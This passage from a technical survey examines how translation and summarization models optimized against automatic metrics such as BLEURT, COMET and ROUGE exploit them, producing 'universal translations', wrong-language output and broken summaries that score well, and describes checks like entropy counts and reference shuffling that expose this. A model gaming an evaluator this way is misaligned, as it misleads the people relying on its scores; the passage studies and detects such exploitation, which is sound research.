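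The researchers also tried quality-estimation metrics, which score a translation against the source sentence alone. When they used one of these, COMET-QE-21, to pick the best of the same 1,000 samples, the larger model's BLEU fell to 15.2 and its expert rating to 3.44. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source. The researchers think MBR decoding avoids this because it compares the samples with one another, so samples unlike the others score poorly.

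BLEURT's success in 2021 may not carry over to stronger translation models. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) used the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro and had raters mark errors in six language directions. Selecting translations by a single trained metric generally did no better than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. It often made the text more fluent but less accurate. In one case, a seller's message that an item had not shipped yet became a message that it was out of stock in the translation two of the metrics favoured. Gemini's ordinary translations were already fluent, which probably left less to gain.

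The raters in that study did not assess the BLEURT-selected translations, but the translations' automatic scores follow a familiar pattern, with BLEURT rising from 77.3 to 82.3 and sentence-level BLEU falling from 26.4 to 21.0. Given how the raters judged translations selected with other metrics, the higher BLEURT score is not good evidence that the translations improved.

### Universal translations

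Further optimization can make BLEURT fail completely. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used *minimum risk training*, which changes the translation model's weights instead of choosing among its samples. Beam search produces a set $C(x)$ of twelve candidates for each source sentence, the metric compares each one with the reference $s$, and training minimizes the expected loss

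$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,s)}\;\sum_{y\in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\Delta(y,s)$$

where $\Delta$ is small when the metric's score is high. Probability moves toward the candidates that the metric likes, the next round of candidates comes from the changed model, and so on. As with the contrastive-margin loss, nothing in this formula holds the model near its starting point.

The researchers trained on one metric at a time, in six language directions, and kept the version of the model that scored highest on that metric. This table covers the runs that targeted BLEURT. The final BLEU scores are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

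| Direction | Training steps to BLEURT's peak | BLEURT | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 5,750 | +15.0% | 28.4 to 0 | −107% | −435% |
| English–Chinese | 3,500 | +29.0% | 37.2 to 1.2 | −95% | −349% |
| English–Finnish | 1,400 | +2.2% | 28.7 to 14.0 | −21% | −8% |
| Chinese–English | 550 | +1.7% | 45.4 to 42.2 | −0.8% | +12% |
| Finnish–English | 250 | +0.3% | 38.1 to 36.7 | −0.6% | +1% |
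| German–English | 100 | +0.4% | 31.4 to 31.0 | −0.5% | +2.6% |

A fall of more than 100% means the score went from positive to negative. In the English–German run, the model gave the identical output for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. This output is a clumsy German passage about a hotel's good location and helpful staff, with a stutter in the middle of one word. For another 386 sentences, the output differed from it by only one capital letter. BLEURT gives this passage 0.87 when the reference is "123", 0.90 when it is "a" and 0.83 when it is a wish for sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well whatever the reference is.

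The model probably writes about hotels because its English–German training corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, which make such sentences easy to produce. The researchers suspect that BLEURT's own training data, which draws on translation corpora and adds a lot of synthetic text, has the same bias. That would explain both why the model produces these sentences and why BLEURT scores them highly, but the researchers did not test this by retraining BLEURT on other data.

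BARTScore, the metric based on a language model's probabilities, was even easier to exploit. BLEU fell by 98% or more in five of the six directions. In German–English, the most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over.

Training for BLEU or BERTScore changed little, and the best version often came within a few hundred steps. Training for COMET or UniTE, another trained metric, caused no obvious collapse. Training for COMET lowered BLEU by 3% to 15% in every translation direction, while the other trained metrics mostly rose. Yan and colleagues think this may mean these metrics are more robust, but they warn that comparing metrics won't reveal any faults they share. The warning matters most for UniTE. Training for one form of it cut English–German BLEU from 28.4 to 17.3, a larger relative fall than optimizing for BLEURT caused in the studies by Shu and Freitag. BERTScore, BLEURT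 and COMET also dropped. No one rated those translations, so it is unclear whether they were any good.

The paper proposes two remedies. The first mixes minimum risk training with the ordinary loss for predicting each token of the reference, and it worked best with a weight of 40% or 60% on the BLEURT part. The second trains for two metrics together, such as BLEURT with BERTScore or BLEURT with COMET. Both stopped the collapse as measured by the automatic scores, and COMET and UniTE rose. COMET's rise is not independent evidence for systems trained on COMET.

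### How far the studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to. Shu and colleagues tested four directions, all into English. Yan and colleagues' three runs into English didn't collapse either, though BLEU fell by between 1% and 7%. The collapses came in translation out of English, with a different, multilingual version of BLEURT. Freitag and colleagues did translate into German, but only by selecting from samples, and their BLEURT v0.2 was trained partly on random sentence pairs to help it recognize very bad translations.

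The amount of optimization also matters. In Yan and colleagues' six runs, the more steps a translation direction was trained for, the larger the share of its BLEU score it lost. BLEU fell sharply in a run where BLEURT kept rising for thousands of steps, but not in one where BLEURT peaked after a few hundred. Even 5,750 steps is only 3.5% of the number the English–German model had needed to learn to translate, so a collapse can come quickly compared with ordinary training.

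The English–German run also went through both stages. Before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose, while BLEU and BERTScore fell. Someone who stopped the run at that point would have seen much the same pattern as in the Japanese–English experiment and might have reported a success.

| Case | BLEU before and after | Relative change | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with BLEURT, larger model | 34.3 to 25.4 | −26% | Better (experts) |
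| Contrastive-margin loss, Japanese–English | 28.8 to 20.8 | −28% | About even (crowd workers) |
| MBR with BLEURT, smaller model | 32.2 to 21.8 | −32% | Worse (experts) |
| Minimum risk training, English–Finnish | 28.7 to 14.0 | −51% | No ratings |
| Minimum risk training, English–German | 28.4 to 0 | −100% | No ratings, but plainly useless |

When a system used to translate competently, a BLEU score near zero reliably indicates that something has gone wrong, but a drop of a quarter to a third is ambiguous.

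### Checks that need no human ratings

Counting repeated outputs would have exposed the hotel passage at once. Yan and colleagues measure repetition by entropy. If $p_j$ is the share of the test set that receives output $j$, then

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

If all 3,003 outputs are different, their entropy is $\log_2 3{,}003 = 11.55$ bits, the same as for the human references. The collapsed model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 ($2^{6.58}$) equally common sentences. MBR decoding is much less prone to this kind of failure because it chooses from samples that the model drew for the sentence being translated.

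Researchers could also detect universal translations like the hotel passage by shuffling the references. They would score every output against its own reference, then against the reference for another sentence, and compare the averages. A real translation should lose most of its BLEURT score with the wrong reference, whereas a universal translation loses almost none. The test takes a few minutes, uses data they already have, and would work even if the model kept its entropy high by rotating among thousands of universal translations.

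COMET, another trained metric, would also have shown the collapse, since its scores turned sharply negative. A second trained metric is much less useful for detecting milder exploitation. Kovacs and colleagues found that translations selected by MetricX-QE, a quality-estimation metric, scored better than greedy decoding on several other trained metrics, including some from the COMET family, although raters thought them worse. One likely reason is that the metrics share training data. Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023), in *MBR and QE Finetuning*, trained translation models on BLEURT-selected output and warned that BLEURT could no longer be used to evaluate them fairly. They added that the version of COMET they relied on was trained on the same human ratings as BLEURT and might favour the same models.

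Output in the wrong language could pass both the repetition count and the shuffling test, because it can still vary from sentence to sentence and match the source in meaning. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to translate, using only MetricX's quality-estimation score as the reward. The share of output in the wrong language rose from 8% to 92%. This collapse did show in BLEU computed on word pieces, which fell from 15.7 to 1.5 for translation out of seven test languages and from 18.8 to 3.3 for translation into them.

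When Liu and colleagues added a reward for using the right language, the result was harder to interpret because the metrics disagreed. For translation out of the test languages, xCOMET, a trained metric that was not part of the reward, rose from 65.7 to 70.8, while BLEU fell from 15.7 to 12.4. This 21% drop in BLEU is close to the one that accompanied real improvement in the larger MBR model. They blame over-translation, which means adding content that is not in the source. Their figures only partly support this, because the new translations were longer than the references (79 tokens on average against 62) but shorter than the starting model's (83).

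They then added a reward for matching the words of the source, and BLEU rose to 18.1, above its starting value, while xCOMET barely changed. Human judges preferred this final model to the original in both language pairs they examined, by 42% to 24% and by 51% to 10%. No one rated the intermediate model, but the comparison suggests that much of its BLEU loss was not necessary for better translation. Training a variant that keeps the gain on an independent metric and recovers the BLEU takes more work than counting repeats, but it can help explain the moderate falls that the simpler checks do not.

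Wrong names are harder to catch. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained on several learned rewards together with chrF. In most of ten language directions, professional translators found fewer errors in these models' output than in the original Gemma 3's. They found more in Japanese–English (13.4 error points against 11.6 at the largest size) because the new model mistranslated more names, although its other errors declined. The outputs still differ from one another and are in the right language and on the right subject, and overlap metrics are as insensitive to a wrong name here as they are in summaries.

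## Translations selected by COMET at the WMT24 competition

Unlike the researchers who optimized translation systems for BLEURT, competition organizers often don't know which metric to distrust, because any team may have used a metric to produce its translations. Organizers faced this problem at the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT24).

*Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) ranked the entries in 11 language directions before the human ratings were ready. The ranking used two trained metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi. CometKiwi is a relative of COMET that scores translations using the source sentence but no reference. Each metric's scores were rescaled to run from 1 for the best system to the number of systems for the worst, and the two were then averaged. Unbabel-Tower70B, from the translation company Unbabel, got 1.0 in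 all 11 directions, ahead of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

Tower generated several candidate translations of each passage and used COMET to choose among them by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. Professional annotators later judged the entries by marking errors in the text, a procedure called Error Span Annotation (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), who worked at Unbabel themselves, report in *Adding Chocolate to MINT* that the human ratings did not put Tower first in every translation direction.

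The organizers took the usual precaution of using metrics other than COMET for the preliminary ranking. They also warned that systems built with COMET or MetricX would score artificially high. They left out BLEU and chrF because those metrics had agreed poorly with human judgments for years.

### What metric interference is

Pombal and colleagues call the problem *metric interference*. Normally a metric $M$ scores a system $h$ on a source text $x$ with a reference $s$:

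$$\hat q = M\big(x,\; h(x),\; s\big)$$

Interference occurs when a metric $M'$ has influenced the output:

$$\hat q = M\big(x,\; h(x;\, M'),\; s\big)$$

$M'$ may be $M$ itself or a metric whose scores correlate with those of $M$ for reasons other than quality. The interference is direct if $M'$ is used to choose among finished outputs, as COMET was for Tower, and indirect if $M'$ affects the model's weights through the selection of training data or through the training signal. Training a policy on a learned reward and then reporting that reward as evidence of quality is indirect interference.

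### COMET selection from English to Chinese

To measure the effect, Pombal and colleagues used a smaller Tower model with 7 billion parameters on the previous year's test set. They drew 20 candidates per passage and used different metrics to choose among them. Drawing 20 candidates limits the KL distance from ordinary sampling to $\log 20$, about 3 nats. The baseline is greedy decoding. Lower MetricX scores are better.

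| Chosen by | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | MetricX | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 1.42 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Based on human evaluations of ordinary systems, a COMET gain of more than one point would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think this overstates the improvement here because the translations were selected using COMET. Nobody rated them by hand, so it is unclear whether they improved at all. The 10% fall in BLEU doesn't show that they got worse, because selecting translations with BLEURT once lowered BLEU by 26% while professional translators found fewer errors.

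Some of the fall in chrF and BLEU may come from sampling rather than from selection by COMET. Unlike the greedy translations, the candidates were random samples, which tend to use less common wording. The study doesn't report scores for a randomly chosen sample, which would have separated the two effects. With 50 candidates instead of 20, COMET rose further, to 88.72, but chrF and BLEU also recovered slightly, to 40.35 and 40.93. If selection by COMET were the only cause of the fall, both should have kept falling.

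Pombal and colleagues then compared the scores passage by passage. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction in about 63% of passages. In roughly 33%, COMET rose while chrF fell, and these passages account for the disagreement between the averages. When they instead compared the 7-billion-parameter model with the 70-billion-parameter one, both using greedy decoding, which doesn't use a metric to choose translations, the two metrics agreed on more than 70% of passages.

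The difference between 63% and 70% is small. The direction of the disagreements changed more, with nearly all of them favouring COMET under COMET selection. Where chrF had not changed, COMET was still up by almost 2 points on average. An evaluator can easily measure this imbalance and use it to find which passages to read first. It doesn't prove exploitation, since harmless rewording could produce the same pattern.

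A comparison of COMET with human scores for the WMT24 entries showed a similar distortion. This is stronger evidence that COMET overrated the translations it was used to select, because human scores don't penalize rewording the way chrF does.

### Why a second trained metric is a poor witness

Trained metrics share training data and have similar architectures, and a simple model shows how this affects an evaluation. Among the candidate translations of one sentence, let $q$ be true quality, $e$ an error that trained metrics share, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ errors specific to individual metrics. Suppose these are all independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Selection by COMET then changes every other metric's score in proportion to that score's covariance with COMET.

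| Score | Made up of | Average change when COMET rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | $q + e + a$ | 1 |
| True quality | $q$ | 1/3 |
| Second trained metric | $q + e + b$ | 2/3 |
| Overlap metric with unrelated errors | $q + c$ | 1/3 |
| Overlap metric that penalizes what $e$ rewards | $q - e + c$ | 0 |

The second trained metric rises two thirds as much as COMET, but only half of that rise reflects better quality. An overlap metric with unrelated errors would measure the quality gain correctly on average. The last row, where trained metrics overrate fluent rewording and overlap metrics penalize it, may be more realistic. There the overlap score stays flat while quality rises, and it would fall if the shared error varied more than quality does.

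Ordinary correlations cannot show which row applies. In the English–Chinese data, COMET's correlation was 0.75 with BLEURT and 0.67 with chrF, but two metrics can correlate because both are right or because both are wrong in the same way. Human ratings of optimized output are needed to distinguish these explanations.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) collected such ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for four datasets, two of news and two of talks. One of the methods it tested chose whichever of 200 candidates the quality-estimation metric COMET-QE scored highest. Each cell gives the annotators' score for ordinary beam search, then for the translations chosen with COMET-QE.

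| Dataset | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 0.580 to 0.601 | 0.738 to 0.746 | 36.0 to 29.8 | 4.28 to 4.19 |
| English–Russian news | 0.536 to 0.621 | 0.695 to 0.713 | 23.9 to 20.3 | 3.62 to 3.25 |
| English–German talks | 0.303 to 0.407 | 0.664 to 0.685 | 29.1 to 27.4 | 3.68 to 3.67 |
| English–French talks | 0.481 to 0.555 | 0.653 to 0.663 | 38.1 to 35.6 | 3.92 to 3.63 |

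BLEU was more useful here than BLEURT. BLEURT scores rose every time, although BLEURT had no part in the selection and comes from a different family of metrics than COMET, but human ratings never did. A second round of annotation, which counted errors in the news translations, gave the same result as the first. Major errors in German rose from 139 to 204, and critical errors in Russian from 49 to 80.

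Fernandes and colleagues tested three other methods that used COMET, and the results show how often BLEU fell even though people rated the translations higher. One method tuned a weighted mix of several quality-estimation metrics to raise COMET, another used COMET for MBR decoding, and the third combined the two. Across the four methods and four datasets, COMET rose in all 16 comparisons with beam search. BLEU rose in five, and people rated the translations significantly better in all five. BLEU fell in the other eleven. People rated the translations lower in five of those and higher in six, though many of these differences were small. On each dataset, the system with the lowest BLEU also had the lowest human rating.

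In this study, a rise in BLEU was good evidence of improvement, but a fall was little more informative than chance unless one compared several optimized systems on the same data. The translation models were also older and weaker, with more room for the kind of improvement that brings a translation closer to its reference.

On newer models, trained metrics can all improve while overlap metrics all get worse. When Kovacs and colleagues used COMET to choose among 128 translations by Gemini 1.0 Pro, sentence-level BLEU fell from 26.4 to 23.2 and chrF from 57.2 to 55.3, on average over 14 translation directions. Scores on MetricX, BLEURT and every COMET metric improved. Raters checked COMET's choices in two directions and did not generally find them better than greedy decoding.

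### Correcting COMET with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues propose MINTADJUST, a correction that needs no human ratings. It replaces a suspect COMET score with the score expected from the other metrics.

1. Take translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as Tower with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with several other metrics. The main version uses chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
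3. Fit a model that predicts the COMET score from the others. The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 small decision trees. Each tree is at most four levels deep, so it sorts translations into no more than 16 groups.
4. Score every competing system's translations with the other metrics, replace each COMET score with the prediction, and rank the systems by their averages.

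Suppose ordinary translations with a certain combination of chrF and MetricX scores have an average COMET score of 86. If the optimized system produces a translation with the same combination but a COMET score of 89, MINTADJUST lowers that score to 86, removing the three points that the other metrics don't support. The adjusted score may still be too high, because the other trained metrics also overrate translations selected by COMET. The researchers hope that using many metrics will reduce the effect of each one's errors.

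To test the method, they compared Tower with each of its WMT24 rivals and measured *soft pairwise accuracy*, which takes confidence into account. For each of $n$ pairs of systems, let $p^h$ be the p-value of a test on the human scores of whether the first system beats the second. It is near 0 if the first is clearly better and near 1 if the second is. Let $p^m$ be the same for the metric. Then

$$\text{SPA} = \frac1n\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big(1-\big|p^h-p^m\big|\Big)$$

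If $p^h$ is 0.01, a metric with $p^m = 0.02$ scores 0.99 for that pair, and one with $p^m = 0.98$ scores 0.03. The strong rivals in this table are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Metric | Tower against all rivals | Tower against strong rivals |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

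COMET, which had selected Tower's translations, did slightly better than the alternatives a careful evaluator would have used instead, and chrF did far worse. MINTADJUST's advantage over plain COMET was negligible across all rivals (0.8278 versus 0.8277) and small among strong ones.

However, these accuracies make the trained metrics look better than they are. Against the strong rivals, CometKiwi and xCOMET got identical accuracies, to four decimal places, in all 11 directions, probably because both scored Tower as the certain winner every time. If so, their accuracy measures only how often people agreed that Tower was better, and a rule that always named Tower the winner, ignoring the translations, would also get about 0.82 against all rivals and 0.65 against strong ones, because Tower was a good system.

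chrF leaned the other way, as the directions with the sharpest contrasts show.

| Direction (strong rivals only) | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.996 | 0.019 |
| English–Russian | 0.985 | 0.036 |
| English–Icelandic | 0.502 | 0.999 |
| English–Japanese | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.218 | 0.788 |

In Czech and Russian, people thought Tower was better than its strong rivals, but chrF ranked it below them. In Japanese–Chinese, people mostly preferred the rivals, and chrF mostly agreed with them. Against strong rivals over the 11 directions, a rule that always ranked Tower lower would score about 0.35, and chrF scored 0.46. An evaluator using chrF alone would have caught most of the cases in which COMET selection had placed Tower too high, but would also have rejected Tower where people preferred it.

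The more informative test varies which metrics MINTADJUST may use. The training translations come from one of three sources: Tower's greedy output, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's output, or the combined output of all the other systems. The ranges below cover all three sources.

| Metrics available to MINTADJUST | Soft pairwise accuracy, all rivals |
|---|---|
| Overlap metrics only | 0.60–0.65 |
| Quality-estimation metrics only | 0.82 |
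| Trained metrics only | 0.82 |
| All metrics | 0.83–0.84 |
| All reference-based metrics, overlap and trained | 0.85–0.87 |

With trained metrics alone, the method does no better than always naming Tower. Adding the overlap metrics chrF and BLEU raises accuracy by about 0.013, whichever translations the method learned from. Then removing the metrics that don't use a reference raises accuracy by another 0.016 to 0.030. Overlap metrics are therefore somewhat useful for correcting trained metrics, even though they rank systems badly by themselves. The reference text seems to matter more than the number of metrics.

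These gains are modest, and they come from one optimized system in one competition. The best combination was also chosen by comparing several on the same test data, so it might do less well on a new system. To use the method, an evaluator also has to know which metric the system was optimized for. A team monitoring its own training run would know this. It could fit the prediction on the starting model's outputs, with the learned reward in place of COMET, and track how far the actual reward rises above the predicted reward during training.

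### Interference through training

Indirect interference is harder to recognize from overlap scores, because the way a model was trained can lower them for its own reasons. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, trained a 13-billion-parameter translation model on preferences that xCOMET-QE supplied. Each source sentence had three translations: one by the model itself, one by GPT-4 and the human reference. The metric's favourite became the chosen translation $y_c$ and its least favourite the rejected one $y_r$. Training used contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which minimizes

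$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right) + \log \pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\right]$$

The first term makes the chosen translation more probable relative to the rejected one, and the second trains the model to imitate the chosen one. The table gives results for translation out of English.

| Model | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF |
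|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Imitation of chosen translations only | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO with all three sources | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO without the human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO with the model's own translations, tuned | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

In the first CPO run, the target metric, xCOMET-QE, and the related CometKiwi rose while chrF fell by 1.8 points. The last run got a higher xCOMET-QE score than the first and almost the same CometKiwi score, but lost only 0.4 points of chrF. Most of the original fall in chrF was therefore a side effect of the training data and wasn't necessary for a higher xCOMET-QE score.

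When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made the reference the chosen translation every time, chrF dropped much further, to 39.81, and xCOMET-QE also dropped, to 86.97. So the metric's frequent rejection of the human references, which could have pushed the model away from their wording, can't be the only reason chrF fell. CPO seems to be unstable when the candidates come from very different sources. No one rated these translations, so the study can show that the chrF loss was avoidable but not whether the remaining gains were real.

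Selecting training data with a metric often causes no divergence. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. For English–Chinese, pairs that CometKiwi selected gave better results than random pairs on every metric, and BLEU rose from 21.7 to 26.2. Exploiting CometKiwi probably wouldn't have brought the model's translations closer to the human references.

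Selecting English–German translations with xCOMET's quality-estimation version raised the standard xCOMET score from 62.3 to 64.9, but chrF fell from 50.8 to 39.6, COMET from 69.3 to 65.5 and CometKiwi from 65.8 to 59.2. BLEURT and the reference-based version of MetricX barely changed. When an overlap metric and several trained metrics all fall while the metric used for selection rises, rewording is no longer a plausible explanation, and a person should look at the output. Here too, there are no human ratings to confirm that selection made the translations worse.

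### Ensembles of metrics

Averaging several metrics is a natural defence, but shared errors limit what it can do. If $K$ metrics each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Five metrics with independent errors would remove 80% of the variance. If $\rho = 0.5$, they remove only 40%, and adding more metrics can never raise the reduction above 50%.

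The organizers of the 2025 competition used a larger ensemble than in 2024, combining MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi with two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, acting as judges (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). They included the judges partly to reduce the bias toward systems that select outputs with trained metrics, then learned that some teams had used the same judging method as a reward. Three of the results for English to Egyptian Arabic are below. MetricX scores closer to zero are better.

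| System | xCOMET | MetricX | CometKiwi | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.388 | −5.7 | 0.658 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 1st |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.267 | −7.6 | 0.552 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 8th |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 0.534 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 10th |

All three trained metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT far ahead, but both judges put it behind. The trained metrics determined the overall result because they supplied three of the five scores, although those scores may not be independent. The judges may also be biased, since GPT-4.1 was grading its own translations. A disagreement this wide is a reason to wait for human ratings.

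For two languages with little training data, Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organizers ranked systems by chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st of 35 in Bhojpuri and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first. This fits the idea that trained metrics overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT in Arabic, but a system can easily be good at Arabic and poor at Bhojpuri. Professional annotators produced the official ranking, using Error Span Annotation for all but two language pairs and a more detailed error scheme for those two (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

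Ensembles have worked better when used to choose the translations. Kovacs and colleagues ranked Gemini's 128 candidates by each of several metrics and kept the one with the best average rank. The ensemble that did best in human ratings included BLEU and chrF alongside MetricX, COMET and BLEURT. Raters found significantly fewer or less serious errors in the translations it selected than in those from greedy decoding, and it was the best method in five of the six translation directions they checked.

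A possible reason is that a mistranslation must score well on most of the metrics for the ensemble to select it. CometKiwi and COMET gave low scores to the mistranslated message about an unshipped item, so the ensemble chose a different translation.

The raters scored greedy decoding and the best ensemble above the human reference translations in all six directions, so closeness to the reference, which chrF and BLEU measure, was a weak guide to quality. In Chinese–English, Kendall's $\tau$ between chrF and the raters' scores for single translations was 0.04, compared with 0.27 for COMET. Trained metrics had chosen most of these translations, which may have distorted both figures. A metric that is a poor measure of quality by itself may still be useful in an ensemble if its errors differ from those of the other metrics.

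## When BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR enters the training loop

A reference metric is an independent check only until someone optimizes a system for it. After Kovacs and colleagues used BLEU and chrF to help choose Gemini's translations, for example, a high BLEU score was no longer independent evidence that those translations were good. In training, a metric usually loses its independence because researchers use it as the reward or to decide when to stop.

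### A summarizer trained on ROUGE

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first trained a model to imitate the reference summaries of about 287,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. They then continued with reinforcement learning, using ROUGE-L as the reward. At each step the model writes two summaries of an article $x$. It builds $\hat{y}$ from the most probable word at every position and draws $y^s$ at random. The loss is

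$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log \pi(y^s_t \mid y^s_{<t}, x)$$

where $r$ is ROUGE-L against the reference. If the random summary scores higher than $\hat{y}$, minimizing the loss makes it more probable, and if it scores lower, less probable. There is no KL penalty.

A third version of the model mixed this loss with the ordinary imitation loss $L_{\text{ML}}$, which rewards the model for predicting each word of the reference:

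$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{ML}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Crowd workers then rated each version's summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, with five workers per summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
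| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L by 3.6 points and lowered readability by 2.6. Relevance, which is closer than readability to what ROUGE is supposed to measure, also fell. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 rose even though they were not part of the reward, so tracking them would not have revealed the drop in quality.

The relative size of the gains was a little more informative. ROUGE-L gained almost four times as much as ROUGE-2 with the ROUGE-L reward alone, but only 1.4 times as much with the mixed loss. On New York Times articles, however, training on the reward alone raised the two metrics about equally. Nobody rated those summaries, so it is unclear whether they stayed readable or became less readable without the comparison showing it.

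The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button ends with "In 11 races", "The race", "In" and "And". The text from the first broken sentence about Lewis Hamilton onward contains 14 words, five of which match the reference, and it raises the summary's ROUGE-1 F1 from 0.48 to 0.51, by a hand count that treats hyphenated words as single words. As in the Reddit example, a few matching names and common words are enough to raise the score. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but nearly all the summaries then ran to the maximum length and many stopped mid-sentence.

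The mixed loss fixed the readability problem even though the imitation term has a weight of only 0.0016. That weight understates the term's influence. The other term is multiplied by the difference in ROUGE between two summaries, which may be only a few hundredths and changes sign from one sample to the next, whereas the imitation term always pushes the model toward the way people write. Yan and colleagues later used a similar mixture to stop the collapse of their BLEURT-trained translators. The mixture does not eliminate factual errors, though. The mixed model's summary of the same article contains the false statement that Button was someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

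### Why BLEU training changed translators so little

In translation, training on BLEU often produced only small gains. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German–English model with BLEU as the reward, and its BLEU score on the test set rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training but gave every output a reward of 1, BLEU rose to 30.72.

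Their explanation starts from the update rule of REINFORCE, the algorithm they used. The model samples a token $y$ and changes its parameters by

$$\Delta\theta \propto r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

With a constant reward, the average update is zero, because

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Each individual update still makes the sampled token more probable, and that token is usually one the model already favored. Most updates therefore concentrate probability further on the most likely tokens, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. In their translation experiment with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the model's next-token distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

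Finding better words is much slower. If the right token has a probability of one in a thousand, the model needs about a thousand samples in that context to produce it once, but the same context rarely appears more than a few times in training. The researchers simulated an easy case, with noise-free rewards and a high learning rate. After 100,000 steps, the best token had become the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. In the real model, when the correct token was not already first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

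Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed the broader conclusion. They made the model's distribution more or less concentrated during training and found that BLEU gains did not depend on how concentrated it was. Rescaling the rewards, for instance, improved BLEU without making the distribution more concentrated. So BLEU can be a useful training signal, though the constant-reward result still shows that a small rise in BLEU need not come from the reward.

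The same effect matters when the policy is trained on a learned reward and BLEU or ROUGE is used only for monitoring. Reinforcement learning can concentrate the policy's distribution whatever the reward is, and this may raise the ROUGE score of random samples, as it probably did for OpenAI's summarizers at high temperatures. A short training run with an uninformative reward would show how much of a change in ROUGE comes from this effect.

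### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU to train general-purpose assistants, with good results, although the poor results on summaries make BLEU look like a bad choice for open-ended tasks.

They began with human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. They dropped ties and used other language models to write reference answers to 889 prompts. The table shows how often each score matched the user's preference.

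| Score | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 65.1% |
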